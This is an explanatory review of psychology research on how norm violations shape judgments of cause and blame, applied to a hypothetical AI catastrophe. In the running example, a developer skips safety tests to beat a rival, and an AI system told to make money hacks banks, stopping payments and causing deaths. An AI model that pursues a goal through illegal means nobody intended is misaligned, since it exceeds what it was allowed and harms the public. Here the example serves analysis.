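# How people assign cause and blame when several causes and broken norms combine, and what this implies for an AI catastrophe

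## What are people judging when they say who caused a disaster?

Causal selection is picking one or a few of an outcome's many causes and treating them as "the" cause. If someone drops a lit match in a dry forest and the forest burns, most people will say that the match caused the fire, even though the fire needed the dry wood and the oxygen in the air just as much. Every event has many causes, as Quillien and Lucas (2023) observe in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, and people choose among them without effort.

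Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people follow a pattern when they single out one condition as the cause of an event, and that much of the pattern has to do with what they regard as normal. Philosophers had long seen little worth studying in this choice. Hitchcock and Knobe quote John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions behind an event, and David Lewis, who developed an influential theory of causation in the 1970s and dismissed singling one out as "invidious discrimination". Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, illustrate the role of normality with an imagined place where people strike matches all the time but oxygen is very rarely present. Fires start there only when oxygen is present, so "the oxygen" would be a sensible answer to the question of what caused one.

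A catastrophe involving an AI system would also have many causes, and people would choose among them in conversation, in the press and in court. Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). This section is about how people judge such cases. Surveys can't show how people ought to judge them, since people might reliably pick the wrong culprit.

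### A running example

A company (the developer, from here on) is close to finishing a powerful AI system, and a rival is close behind. To release first, the developer skips safety tests that its own policy requires. A customer gives the released system the innocuous goal of making money. The system chooses to do this by breaking into banks, on such a scale that payments stop across several countries and people die in the resulting shortages.

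In the story, the tests would have exposed the behaviour and kept the system off the market. Even untested, the system would have harmed nobody if it had kept to lawful ways of making money. So the catastrophe required both the early release and the system's conduct.

The developer's "racing" means releasing a system sooner, or with less testing, to stay ahead of competitors. A "misaligned" AI system is one that pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The system's part of the story is based on one that Carro and Lagnado gave participants, in which a user tells an AI system to generate money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. No experiment has tested the whole story, including the racing developer, so we can only infer what people would say about it from experiments on its parts.

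### Four judgments that can come apart

People who answer the question "who caused this?" may be answering any of several questions.

One thing people judge is whether something was a cause at all. Under the traditional legal test, the but-for test, X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened but for X. A great many things pass this test. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, point out that your good mood today may depend on the sunshine, but it also depends on your grandparents having met and on your not being covered in poisonous spiders. In the running example, the skipped tests and the hacking pass, but so do the customer's request and the invention of electronic banking. The test also excludes some things it shouldn't. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed, neither shot passes, because the victim would have died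 without it, yet the law counts both as causes.

People also judge how much of a cause something was. They will say, for example, that a good mood came mostly from a nice dinner and partly from the weather, and researchers record such answers as numbers on a scale. Whether causation itself comes in degrees is disputed. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, thinks the numbers need not mean that it does, because participants are usually asked how far they agree that C caused E, which is not quite the same as how much C caused E. He also notes that people in one set of experiments did not count a factor that is always present as a cause at all, which complicates the match example, since oxygen is nearly always present. So the line between "a weak cause" and "no cause" is less firm in people's minds than in a philosopher's definition.

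Blame is moral criticism of an agent for an outcome, and an outcome can have a cause with nobody to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants were more inclined to call the red wire the cause, even though it makes no sense to blame a wire. Blame for an outcome also differs from the wrongness of an act. In another of their stories, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a risky drug, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. The doctor did something wrong, but there is no bad outcome to blame anyone for. Likewise, skipping the safety tests would have been wrong even if the system had turned out harmless. Knobe and Shapiro use this distinction in their account of legal causation. They argue that people first judge whether an act was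 wrong, that this judgment influences what they see as the cause of the harm, and that their view of the cause then influences whom they hold responsible.

Children distinguish some of these judgments by the age of four. In *Cause and fault in development*, Rose, Hou and colleagues told children about Andy, who hits Suzy with his bike so that she falls into a fence and it breaks. Three-year-olds named Suzy in answer to every question. Four-year-olds said that Suzy "broke" the fence, but that Andy "caused" it to break and that it was his "fault". The wording of the question clearly matters, and in this story the four-year-olds chose the same person for "caused" and "fault". That overlap is one reason some researchers suspect that "cause" can simply mean "is morally responsible for". *Causation and norms of proper functioning* discusses this dispute.

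Legal fault is another separate judgment. A fault share is the percentage of legal fault that a juror assigns to a party, and the shares must add up to 100. A duty to pay also doesn't always depend on blame. In four studies of accidents between strangers, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (*Must Torts Be Wrongs?*) found that, depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of people assign liability to someone who was not negligent.

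Carro and Lagnado caught several of these judgments coming apart in a single experiment. In one version of their story the user tells the AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system obeys. Participants answered on separate scales from 0 to 100:

| | Cause | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| AI system | 62.2 | 47.4 |

Participants' estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the user did not reliably differ from their estimates of how likely it would have been without the AI system. The user and the system were therefore about equal on something like the but-for test, but their causal ratings differed, and their blame ratings differed much more. The two causal ratings add up to 144 because participants could rate one party highly without lowering the other's rating. The ratings are therefore not shares, unlike the points a juror assigns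 when dividing 100 points of fault between the parties.

### Norms

A norm is a standard that an event can meet or break. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish three kinds. A statistical norm is what usually happens, so a sunny winter in Oregon breaks one. A prescriptive norm is a standard for what should happen, such as a moral rule, a law or a company policy. A police officer who denies a suspect their rights breaks a prescriptive norm, even in a town where officers do it every day. A norm of proper functioning is a standard for how a device or an organ should work, such as the design that keeps the red wire away from the battery.

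McDonald stresses in *Norms in Actual Causation* that an act can meet one norm and break another. Racing to develop AI may well be such an act. If every developer skips safety tests, skipping them is statistically normal but still against the rules. People seem to blend these two considerations when they judge what is normal. In research that Knobe and Shapiro describe, participants asked for a "normal" amount of television to watch in a day gave a figure between the amount they thought average and the amount they thought ideal. If people judge safety tests the same way, one developer's skipped tests would seem less abnormal when the whole industry skips them, though still not acceptable.

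The system's conduct is harder to classify. Someone who thinks of the system as an agent will say it broke the law, and someone who thinks of it as a product will say it malfunctioned, but either way it did something abnormal.

### When both causes are needed and when one is enough

A conjunctive structure is one in which the outcome happens only if all the causes are present: a motion detector that goes off only when two people are in the room. In a disjunctive structure any one of the causes will do: the detector goes off when at least one person is in the room. Icard and colleagues write this as a small piece of arithmetic. Let C and A stand for the two causes, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The outcome E is then

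- conjunctive: E = min(C, A)
- disjunctive: E = max(C, A)

When both people walk in, both formulas give 1, so anyone watching sees the same events. The cases differ in what would have happened if one person had stayed outside. With C = 0 and A = 1, the first (conjunctive) formula gives 0 and the second (disjunctive) gives 1. Each person therefore passes the but-for test only in the conjunctive case. People's judgments are sensitive to this difference, since breaking a norm tends to raise a cause's rating in conjunctive cases and lower it in disjunctive ones.

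The running example is conjunctive, since the catastrophe needed both the release and the system's conduct. It differs from the motion detector case because the developer's release comes first and makes the system's conduct possible, whereas the two people enter the room independently. It also differs from many of the standard stories, where only one of two people breaks a rule, because the developer and the system both did something abnormal.

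The case changes if the rival would have released a similar system a month later, just as badly tested and with the same result. The developer's release then fails the but-for test, because without it the catastrophe would still have happened, only later and from a different system. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It differs from a disjunctive case because only the developer's release is actually present, whereas in a disjunctive case both causes are. In Hitchcock and Knobe's version, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to do it if Assassin doesn't. Victim would have died either way, but Assassin, not Backup, caused the death.

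Woodward argues that in pre-emption cases norms make little or no difference to who counts as the cause. He cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions, in which people rated the cause that got there first at the top of the scale and the other at zero, regardless of how often each kind of event occurred. Those experiments varied only frequency, and he relies on intuition for broken social rules. If he is right, most people would still regard the developer as a cause even if a rival would have caused the same catastrophe, though they might blame the developer less. If the rival had actually released its system at the same time, and either system alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, the structure would be disjunctive and different findings would apply.

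### How the experiments work

Nearly all of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written stories. Researchers write two or more versions that differ in one feature, give each version to a different group of people, and ask every group the same question. The best-known story concerns a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors must buy their own. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has none left. In a second version, which Icard and colleagues set beside the first, professors may take pens too. The same people take the same pens with the same result, so if the professor gets a different causal rating, the rule must be responsible. (He does get a higher one when he breaks it.)

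Participants usually rate how much they agree with a statement such as "Professor Smith caused the problem", often from 1 to 7. In some studies, such as Carro and Lagnado's, they answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask people to name the cause. Güver describes a story in which a cat startles Lauren, who sidesteps into the path of Mark, a rollerblader, and collides with him. Most participants named the cat, but most named Mark once the researchers added a rule against rollerblading on the footpath.

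When people answer with ratings, researchers compare the average in each group. If they assigned people to groups at random and the gap is too large to put down to chance, the feature they changed moved the average, but the averages don't show how many people it affected. Twelve people who all answer 5 on the seven-point scale have a mean of 5, and so do twelve people of whom eight answer 7 and four answer 1. Real answers may look more like the second pattern. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022) reports a reanalysis of four earlier studies in which most answers were all-or-nothing, with some in between. In a follow-up experiment, people gave in-between answers more often when they were unsure, so a middling rating can mean "a weak cause" or just "I don't know". A jury with eight people who are certain and four who are certain of the opposite will deliberate very differently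 from one with twelve people who half agree.

The stories also state facts that would be uncertain in real life. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had done so that their participants, British and American volunteers on a paid survey site, would not have to wonder. After a real catastrophe, the developer's lawyers would contest whether the skipped tests would have caught the problem.

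## How does breaking a norm change who counts as the cause?

Breaking a norm affects how strongly people rate the norm-breaker as a cause, and it can also lower their rating of the other cause. Psychologists worked out these effects over roughly a decade, mostly using stories in which two people do the same small thing but a rule forbids one of them from doing it.

### The professor and the pens

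Knobe and Fraser's 2008 study used the story of the professor and the receptionist's pens. In their version, professors take pens as routinely as the assistants do, although the receptionist has repeatedly emailed them about the rule. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues point out in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014) that the professor and the assistant also raise the chance of the problem by the same amount. Yet participants agreed more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

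This is abnormal selection, the tendency to select the cause that broke a norm or was unusual. But the professor and the assistant differ in more than whether they were allowed to take pens, and some participants may just think badly of professors. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, avoided this problem by comparing the rule-breaking professor with one who is allowed to take pens. The rule-breaker got a higher causal rating. This is an example of abnormal inflation, the tendency to give a cause a higher rating when it violates a norm, in cases where all the causes were needed. Both were needed here, because the receptionist would still have had a pen if either person had left one. Phillips and colleagues deliberately reused published stories, which gave them less room to pick material that suited their theory.

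The effect depends on whether the person judging thinks a norm was broken. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) describe a 2008 study in which people who thought abortion wrong were more likely to see a doctor who performed one as the cause of what happened next. So people who think a developer was right to race might not rate it any higher as a cause. Gill and colleagues also cite evidence that the effect holds for omissions, which matters for the running example because the developer's offence there is something it failed to do.

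### When someone else breaks the rule

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a court had to decide whether a person who sold gunpowder to a child had caused the child's injuries. After the sale, the child's mother and aunt hid the gunpowder where they knew the child could find and reach it. The child did, and was hurt. The court held that the seller could not be considered the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

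The court treated the relatives' negligence as relevant to whether the seller was a cause, even though it didn't change the sale. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary people reason the same way. They used "superseding" to mean that people rate one cause as less causal because a different cause violated a norm. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect in chains of events, where the first person seems less of a cause if the second person acts voluntarily. In *Carter v. Towne*, though, the relatives' negligence made the difference, and Kominsky and colleagues set out to vary only whether the other cause violated a norm.

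In the first story, Sue and Bill end up with a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique store. Bill gets the right one from a friend, buying it in one version and stealing it in the other. Sixty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks) rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Sue and Bill each caused the two of them to have the pair. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he bought the bookend and 5.97 when he stole it. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37 when Bill stole, although she did the same thing in both versions.

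The researchers report a flaw in the experiment. They intended owning a pair of bookends to be a neutral outcome, but participants rated it as bad when Bill had stolen his half (2.93 on a scale where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.70 when he had bought it). Participants may have lowered Sue's causal rating because she was innocent and they were reluctant to connect her with something bad.

In the next experiment, with 120 people, Kominsky and colleagues also varied whether the outcome was good or bad. Billy and Suzy work for the same company and both log on to a central computer at 9 am. Company rules either allow Billy to do this or forbid it. When both log on at once, the computer unexpectedly deletes some emails, which contain either dangerous viruses or important customer information. When Billy broke the rule, his average causal rating rose from 3.97 to 5.98 and Suzy's fell from 4.12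 to 2.13. Suzy's rating also fell when the outcome was good, from 4.27 to 2.90. A wish to protect her from blame can hardly explain that drop, since deleting viruses is nothing to be blamed for.

Superseding may still have been stronger when the outcome was bad. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply that Suzy's rating fell by about 2.6 points with a bad outcome and 1.4 with a good one. The difference between those drops was not quite large enough to rule out chance, and the bad outcome was only the loss of some emails.

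### When either cause would have been enough

Kominsky and colleagues then used the motion detector to test whether superseding depends on the causal structure. Suzy is supposed to arrive at 9 am, and Billy is either supposed to arrive then too or has been told to stay away. Both arrive at 9 and the detector goes off. When the detector needed two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy had broken the rule. If one person was enough, Billy's wrongdoing didn't change her rating, which makes sense, since she would have set it off without him.

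The same thing happened with an event that was merely unlikely. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. The coin comes up heads and the dice total 12. Some participants read that he needed both heads and a high enough roll to win, and others read that either was enough. In one version he had to roll higher than 2, which is very likely, and in another higher than 11, which is very unlikely. When he needed both, participants were much less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip if the roll he needed was unlikely. When either was enough, the odds on the dice hardly affected their answers.

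Neither experiment included a rating of the unusual cause itself. Icard and colleagues collected that rating two years later. They had predicted from a formula, which the next section explains, that breaking a norm would lower a cause's rating in disjunctive cases. They knew of no earlier work that had considered this possibility, and other theories of the time predicted either the usual increase or no effect.

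The first experiment used four stories, including the motion detector. In the other three, a bridge collapses after someone ignores a signal, a computer network loses information after someone violates company policy, and a car starts after someone steals from a friend. The analysis covered the 426 of 480 participants who correctly answered questions about the rule and the causal structure. A second experiment replaced the broken rules with unlikely events. In one story, Professor Smith needs approval for new computers from both of two committees or, in another version, from either one, and one of the committees almost never approves anything. That experiment also began with 480 people, but 110 failed the check questions.

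The table gives the average ratings on the seven-point scale from all four experiments. "Normal" means that nobody broke a rule or that the event was likely.

| Source | What participants rated | Both needed: normal | Both needed: norm broken | Either enough: normal | Either enough: norm broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kominsky and colleagues | Suzy, when Billy may break a rule | 4.11 | 2.46 | 4.62 | 4.53 |
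| Kominsky and colleagues | The coin flip, when the dice roll may be unlikely | 5.19 | 2.88 | 4.27 | 4.46 |
| Icard and colleagues | Billy, who may break a rule himself | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Icard and colleagues | An event that may itself be unlikely | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The right-hand columns of the last two rows show abnormal deflation. When either cause alone would have been enough, people give a cause a lower causal rating if it violates a norm. If Billy comes in after being told to stay away, people think he did less to set off the detector than if he had been expected. One possible explanation is that Suzy was going to set it off anyway, so his arrival seems irrelevant.

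Deflation is smaller than inflation. Breaking a rule lowered Billy's causal rating by about 0.9 points when either person's action was enough for the outcome, and raised it by about 2.2 when both were needed. Deflation was about the same size in all four stories, but inflation was weaker in the car story, where the outcome was good. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may not like to give a wrongdoer credit for something good. Unlikely events produced less than half as much inflation as broken rules. If that holds for AI, skipping tests would raise a developer's causal rating more when it breaks the developer's own safety policy than when it is merely uncommon among developers.

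### When both causes break a norm

In all of these stories, at most one party does something abnormal, while in the running example more than one does. The closest evidence on that case comes from Gill and colleagues, who varied each party's conduct independently in stories where both causes were needed.

One of the stories is set in a library with two copies of a new best-seller. Sam and Brook each leave with one, so a third reader finds none on the shelf. Each man either checks his copy out properly or, realising that he owes too much in late fees to borrow it, checks that nobody is watching and slips it into his bag. In the four versions, neither steals, only Sam does, only Brook does, or both do. Participants rated only Sam, which makes him the focal cause and Brook the alternate cause. The study used five such stories, including one adapted from the pen story, and each of its 1,000 participants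 read one version of one story.

Sam's rating rose when he broke a rule and fell when Brook did, as the earlier experiments would suggest. The new finding is that the size of each effect depends on what the other person did. Breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points if Brook had behaved properly and by 2.75 if Brook had broken a rule too. Brook's wrongdoing lowered Sam's rating more when Sam had behaved properly (by 0.88 points) than when he hadn't (by 0.43). The difference between 2.30 and 2.75 is fairly small, and Gill and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

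They then ran the same test on things that malfunction, with 3,000 participants. One story used the machine with the red and black wires, which buzzes when both wires touch the battery. The designer may or may not have meant each wire to touch it. The other story was about an alien that turns blue and has two organs, a "puzzer" and a "denizer", either of which may be malfunctioning. The pattern was the same and rather clearer. A part's own malfunction raised its rating by 0.98 points if the other part worked properly and by 1.55 if it didn't. The other part's malfunction lowered the rating by 1.49 points if the part being rated worked properly and by 0.92 if it didn't.

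These differences can be added up to show what happens when both parties break a norm. Each figure is the change in the focal cause's rating compared with the case in which neither did:

| Who broke a norm | People breaking moral rules | Parts malfunctioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the focal cause | +2.30 | +0.98 |
| Only the alternate cause | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| Both | +1.87 | +0.06 |

When two people both break the rules, each is rated as a cause well above where they are rated when both keep them. With two faulty parts, the increase and the decrease almost cancel out. The difference between people and things may not explain this contrast, because the stories also differed in other ways, and so did the questions. Participants judged whether Sam "caused" the shortage, but in the case of the parts they judged whether the buzzing happened "because" the red wire touched the battery.

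The results also count against a natural explanation of superseding, that a fixed amount of causation is divided among the causes. On that view, if Bill becomes more of a cause by stealing, Sue has to become less of one, and two wrongdoers could not both become more of a cause. But if people would have rated Brook as they rated Sam (nothing in the stories suggests otherwise), the sum of the two ratings would be about 3.7 points higher when both steal than when neither does.

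Gill and colleagues make a subtler argument against a fixed total, which applies to the faulty parts as well. If the total were fixed, Brook would lose whatever Sam gained by breaking a rule. Sam gains more when Brook has also broken a rule (2.75 points versus 2.30), so Brook should lose more in that case too, but he loses less (0.43 points versus 0.88). Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, since people who already rate a thief at 6 or 7 have little room to adjust their rating. The simpler argument from the sum doesn't have this weakness, because a cap on the ratings could only have made the sum smaller.

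Disjunctive cases, where either cause alone is enough to produce the outcome, also support this. People rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke the rule about the motion detector, but they didn't rate Suzy as more of one. So people may rate an AI system as a strong cause and still hold the developer responsible.

### Things that malfunction

Many people will think of an AI system as a product, so it matters whether people rate a machine as a cause in the way they rate a wrongdoer. *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, by Jonathan Phillips and Jonathan Kominsky, includes an experiment that compares a rule-breaking person with a faulty device. In the scenario, a university department has a vending machine with three levers. Professor Smith always pulls the red one and an administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get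 one.

In the basic version, both levers dispense pencils, as they should, and both people may use the machine. In another version, professors may not take pencils, and Smith knows this. In a third, the red lever is meant to dispense erasers. Smith wants an eraser, but the lever is faulty and gives him a broken pencil along with the eraser. He is new to the department and doesn't know about the fault. Some participants judged who caused the problem (Smith, the assistant or both), and others judged what caused it (the red lever, the black lever or both).

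When Smith broke the rule, people tended to pick him over the assistant, but didn't tend to pick his lever over the other lever. When his lever was faulty, they tended to pick it over the other lever, but didn't tend to pick Smith over the assistant. In each case, the preference applied only to whichever of the two had broken a norm, even though Smith was operating the lever both times. The faulty lever malfunctioned often, so the result doesn't depend on the fault being surprising. About a third of the 403 participants failed questions testing whether they understood the fairly complicated story, but *Causation and norms of proper functioning* reports that the main results were the same with them included.

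In *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019), Kominsky and Phillips found that a malfunction affects causal judgments about an artefact in much the same way as immoral conduct affects causal judgments about a person. This is hard to explain if people pick out the norm-breaker because they want someone to blame, since people don't normally blame objects. A critic could reply that the stories make objects sound like agents, for example by saying that a lever "gives" you a broken pencil, so readers may blame the object a little.

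Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, used videos of colliding balls instead of stories. Two balls collide, and one heads for a goal past a paddle that could block it. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it was about to do. The video stopped before the ball arrived, and participants chose what *would* cause it to reach the goal. In the first experiment, with 275 people, they chose the collision or the paddle more often when it was the one that broke the norm, in all three videos. In a later experiment, varying how much the objects seemed like agents made no difference to the effect. People therefore seem to favour the norm-breaker even before the outcome happens, and answers to surveys that ask what would cause an AI catastrophe may reflect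 the same tendency.

### Replications and failures

Inflation and superseding have held up well. Both appeared in each of the large experiments by Gill and colleagues. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) also found both in a very different task with 999 people, reported in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. Joe reaches into two boxes without looking. He wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one and a blue ball from the other, and he draws both. Participants see a picture showing what proportion of the balls in each box are the right colour, from 10% to 100%, and rate how far drawing the green ball caused him to win. They gave higher ratings when green balls were rarer and lower ratings when blue balls were rarer.

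In this task, the ratings departed from their trend when a draw was certain. Morris and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. When every ball in the left box was green, the average rating for drawing green was 0.27, compared with the more than 0.4 expected from the trend at lower probabilities. When the blue ball was certain instead, the rating for green was 0.70, compared with about 0.54 expected from the trend. People seem to discount a condition that is always present, such as the oxygen in a forest fire, when they judge what caused an outcome.

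Morris and colleagues also tested the disjunctive version, in which either ball wins the dollar, on 1,013 people. They found deflation again, as people rated drawing a green ball lower when green balls were rarer. People also rated the green ball slightly higher when the blue one was rarer, which is the opposite of superseding. The motion detector and dice experiments had found no such effect when either cause was enough. With about a thousand people giving five ratings each, Morris and colleagues could detect an effect that an experiment with 107 usable answers would probably miss.

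A more recent test, *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025), replaced stories and stated odds with animated stars that spin when switched on, some more reliably than others. Participants learned how reliable each star was by watching it four times. Two stars then went on top of a music box, which played either only if both spun (the conjunctive case) or if at least one did (the disjunctive case). Among 51 adults, 78% of those who saw a conjunctive case picked the less expected event as the cause, and 79% of those who saw a disjunctive case picked the more expected one. In a second experiment, with 55 adults and different odds, the figures were 67% and 86%. The reversal between the two structures appeared in both experiments, though the 67% was not reliably better than guessing.

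In these two experiments, by contrast, 61 of the 64 children aged five to seven picked the more expected event whatever the structure. Many had first answered "both", which is correct, and chose one only when the experimenter insisted. In a third experiment, which used billiard balls so that the children could see how the mechanism worked, more of them picked the unusual cause in the conjunctive case. When the norm is a social rule, children favour the rule-breaker by age five. Ozdemir and Walker describe a children's version of the pen story in which a bear and a hedgehog take five pens each, although only bears are allowed to, and five-year-olds tend to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. This fits the idea that the effect starts with rules and only later extends to unexpected events, but Ozdemir and Walker leave the question open.

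The clearest failures to find these effects come from studies that present numbers or data. Gill and colleagues searched Morris and colleagues' ratings for the pattern they had found when both causes break a norm, but did not find it. They could not tell whether the pattern is missing for unlikely events in general or only for tasks that look like arithmetic. They also cite studies of how people infer causes in which broken rules seemed to matter only to participants who read a story, not to those who got the information in quantitative form. Broken rules might therefore affect an engineer looking at incident rates less than a juror, who hears something like a story.

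The other weakness is which participants were counted. Gill and colleagues excluded 383 people from their first experiment, leaving 1,000, and 2,060 from their second, leaving 3,000, because they had failed a check on the norm in the story or for technical reasons such as a shared internet address. Excluding people who failed the check makes sense for studying how a broken norm affects those who noticed it. But we learn less about how the public would judge a catastrophe, since people who hear of it from headlines may not know which safety rules applied.

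### The developer and the AI system

The running example is conjunctive, so the safety tests and the system's own good conduct can be seen as two safeguards, either of which would have prevented the disaster. Ozdemir and Walker's music box has the same structure. If it plays when at least one star spins, it is silent only when both fail to spin, so the silence is a conjunctive outcome. What follows is inference, because none of these experiments involved an AI system and in most of them the two causes were independent of each other.

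Suppose first that only the system breaks a norm. The developer runs every test its policy requires, but the tests miss the problem and the system then robs banks. Inflation should raise the system's causal rating, and superseding should lower the developer's. The developer is then in roughly the same position as the seller in *Carter v. Towne*, whose causal role looked smaller because of what someone else did afterwards.

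Now suppose that only the developer breaks a norm. It skips the tests, but the system makes its money by lawful trading, as its designers intended, and the volume of trading stops the payments. The same two effects should raise the developer's rating and lower the system's.

In the actual example, both the developer and the system break a norm. If people think of the system as an agent that broke the law, the library story is the nearest match, and both ratings should be well above what they would be if neither party had done anything wrong. The system's misconduct should still lower the developer's rating a little, but only about half as much as if the developer had run its tests. The reductions would be 0.43 and 0.88 points if the numbers carried over, though there is no particular reason to expect that. People free to name more than one cause might well name both. *Plural Causes* (2026)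 treats selecting several causes at once as a normal part of how people explain events.

If people think of the system as a faulty product, the prediction is less clear. Gill and colleagues paired wrongdoers with wrongdoers and faulty parts with faulty parts, and the vending machine story never combined a rule-breaking professor with a faulty lever. The usual effects should still apply, so the malfunction should raise the system's rating and lower the developer's, though how far the developer's would fall is unknown. With two faulty parts, the losses were large enough to cancel the gains.

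How much the developer's decision to release the system looks like the cause should also depend on how surprising the system's behaviour seems. In Joe's game, people gave one draw a much higher causal rating when the other was certain to succeed. Similarly, the release should look more like the cause if people think an untested system of this kind was bound to do something terrible, and less like it if they see the hacking as a freak event. The analogy is loose because Joe's two draws are independent, but it suggests that arguing nobody could have expected the behaviour would help the developer, at least on causal ratings.

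The predictions change if two rival developers release dangerous systems at the same time and either system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose one developer ran its tests, which missed the problem, and the other skipped them. Deflation implies that the careless developer would get a lower causal rating than if it had run its tests too, while the careful developer's rating should stay about the same or rise slightly. These predictions cover only causal ratings, and people could still blame the careless developer more. In a real race both developers would probably have cut corners, but Gill and colleagues tested double violations only where both causes were needed.

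## Why do broken norms affect judgments of cause?

Psychologists disagree about whether norms are part of causal judgment or distort it from outside. On one view, people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and norms affect which alternatives they imagine. On other views, people's ratings of causes reflect a wish to blame someone, a second meaning of the word "cause", or an effort to tell a listener something useful. All these views can explain why people single out the professor who breaks a rule by taking a pen as the cause, but they predict different judgments about some AI catastrophes.

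### The necessity and sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues turned the first view into a formula, the necessity and sufficiency model. In this model, a cause is necessary for an outcome if it passes the but-for test, and sufficient if the outcome would still have followed from it even if other circumstances had been different.

Suppose someone is wondering whether the developer's release caused the catastrophe in the running example. On this model, they imagine one possibility at a time:

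1. They imagine either that the release happened or that it didn't.
2. If they imagine no release, they leave everything else as it was and check whether the catastrophe disappears. This is a test of necessity.
3. If they imagine the release, they also imagine afresh how the system behaves, and check whether the catastrophe still happens. This is a test of sufficiency.
4. Each test scores 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The strength of the cause is the average score.

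Norms affect what people imagine happening. In earlier studies that Icard and colleagues cite, people asked how a story might have gone differently tended to mention what was usual or right. So if the release broke a rule, people should often imagine it not happening and mostly test whether it was necessary for the outcome, whereas if it broke no rule, they should mostly test whether it was sufficient for it.

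Let F be the focal cause and A the alternate cause, with the values 1 and 0 as before. P(F=1) is the probability that a person imagines the focal cause occurring. It isn't an estimate of how likely the event was, since someone may think that a reckless developer was bound to release its system and still find it easy to imagine the developer holding back. In general,

strength of F = P(F=0) × necessity + P(F=1) × sufficiency.

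In a conjunctive structure the outcome always disappears without F, so necessity is 1. With F, the outcome follows only if A occurs too, so sufficiency is P(A=1). The formula becomes

P(F=0) + P(F=1)P(A=1).

In a disjunctive structure where both causes actually occurred, taking F away changes nothing, because A is still there and is enough. Necessity is therefore 0. Sufficiency is 1, because F brings about the outcome whatever else happens. All that remains is

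P(F=1).

The second formula does not include the alternate cause, so the model predicts no superseding in disjunctive cases. The formula also gives a focal cause a lower score when people are less ready to imagine it. Icard and colleagues predicted this effect, called abnormal deflation, and then found it. None of the older measures of causal strength they checked matched more than two of the three patterns known before then. One of these measures, the difference a cause makes to the probability of the outcome, reduces to P(A=1) in conjunctive cases, so it produces superseding but not inflation.

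### The numbers for the running example

Suppose that people imagine conduct occurring 80% of the time if it conforms to the norms and 30% of the time if it violates them. These figures are only for illustration. The conjunctive formula then gives:

| Who broke a norm | Calculation | Strength of the focal cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Only the focal cause | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.94 |
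| Only the alternate cause | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.79 |

In the third row, the developer's release is the focal cause and only the system breaks a norm. Out of 100 imagined possibilities, the developer holds back in 20, and the catastrophe never happens in those. The release goes ahead in the other 80, and the system robs banks in 24 of them (30%). The tests therefore succeed in 44 of the 100 possibilities. As Gill and colleagues point out, real people probably imagine only a few possibilities, so one person's answer could differ noticeably from this average.

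Suppose the system has misbehaved, and the public first believes that the developer ran its tests, then learns that it skipped them to beat a rival. In the model, the developer's causal rating rises from 0.44 to 0.79, while the system's falls from 0.94 to 0.79. If the system had behaved properly, the same news would have raised the developer's rating only from 0.84 to 0.94. The model therefore predicts that the discovery of racing raises the developer's rating more when the system has also misbehaved. Gill and colleagues designed their experiments on double violations to test this prediction, and found a difference in the predicted direction, but a much smaller one.

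The formula treats the two causes as independent, but they may not be. Racing could have caused the misalignment by leaving the developer no time to find and fix the problem. Someone who believes this will more readily imagine the system's misconduct after imagining the rushed release. If they then imagine the misconduct 60% of the time instead of 30%, the developer's score when both break norms is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88. Icard and colleagues did not test this case. They modelled two separate causes of one effect and left other arrangements to later work.

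They also didn't test whether people imagine possibilities one at a time. The formula could still be correct if people don't, because P(F=1) could stand for how normal the cause seems.

### Rival models of the same kind

Gill and colleagues compare the model with two others in which people also imagine alternatives. One is the SAMPLE model, which Morris and colleagues proposed after their experiment with the coloured balls. In a conjunctive structure, it gives the focal cause a strength of

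P(F=0)P(A=1) / [P(F=0)P(A=1) + P(A=0)].

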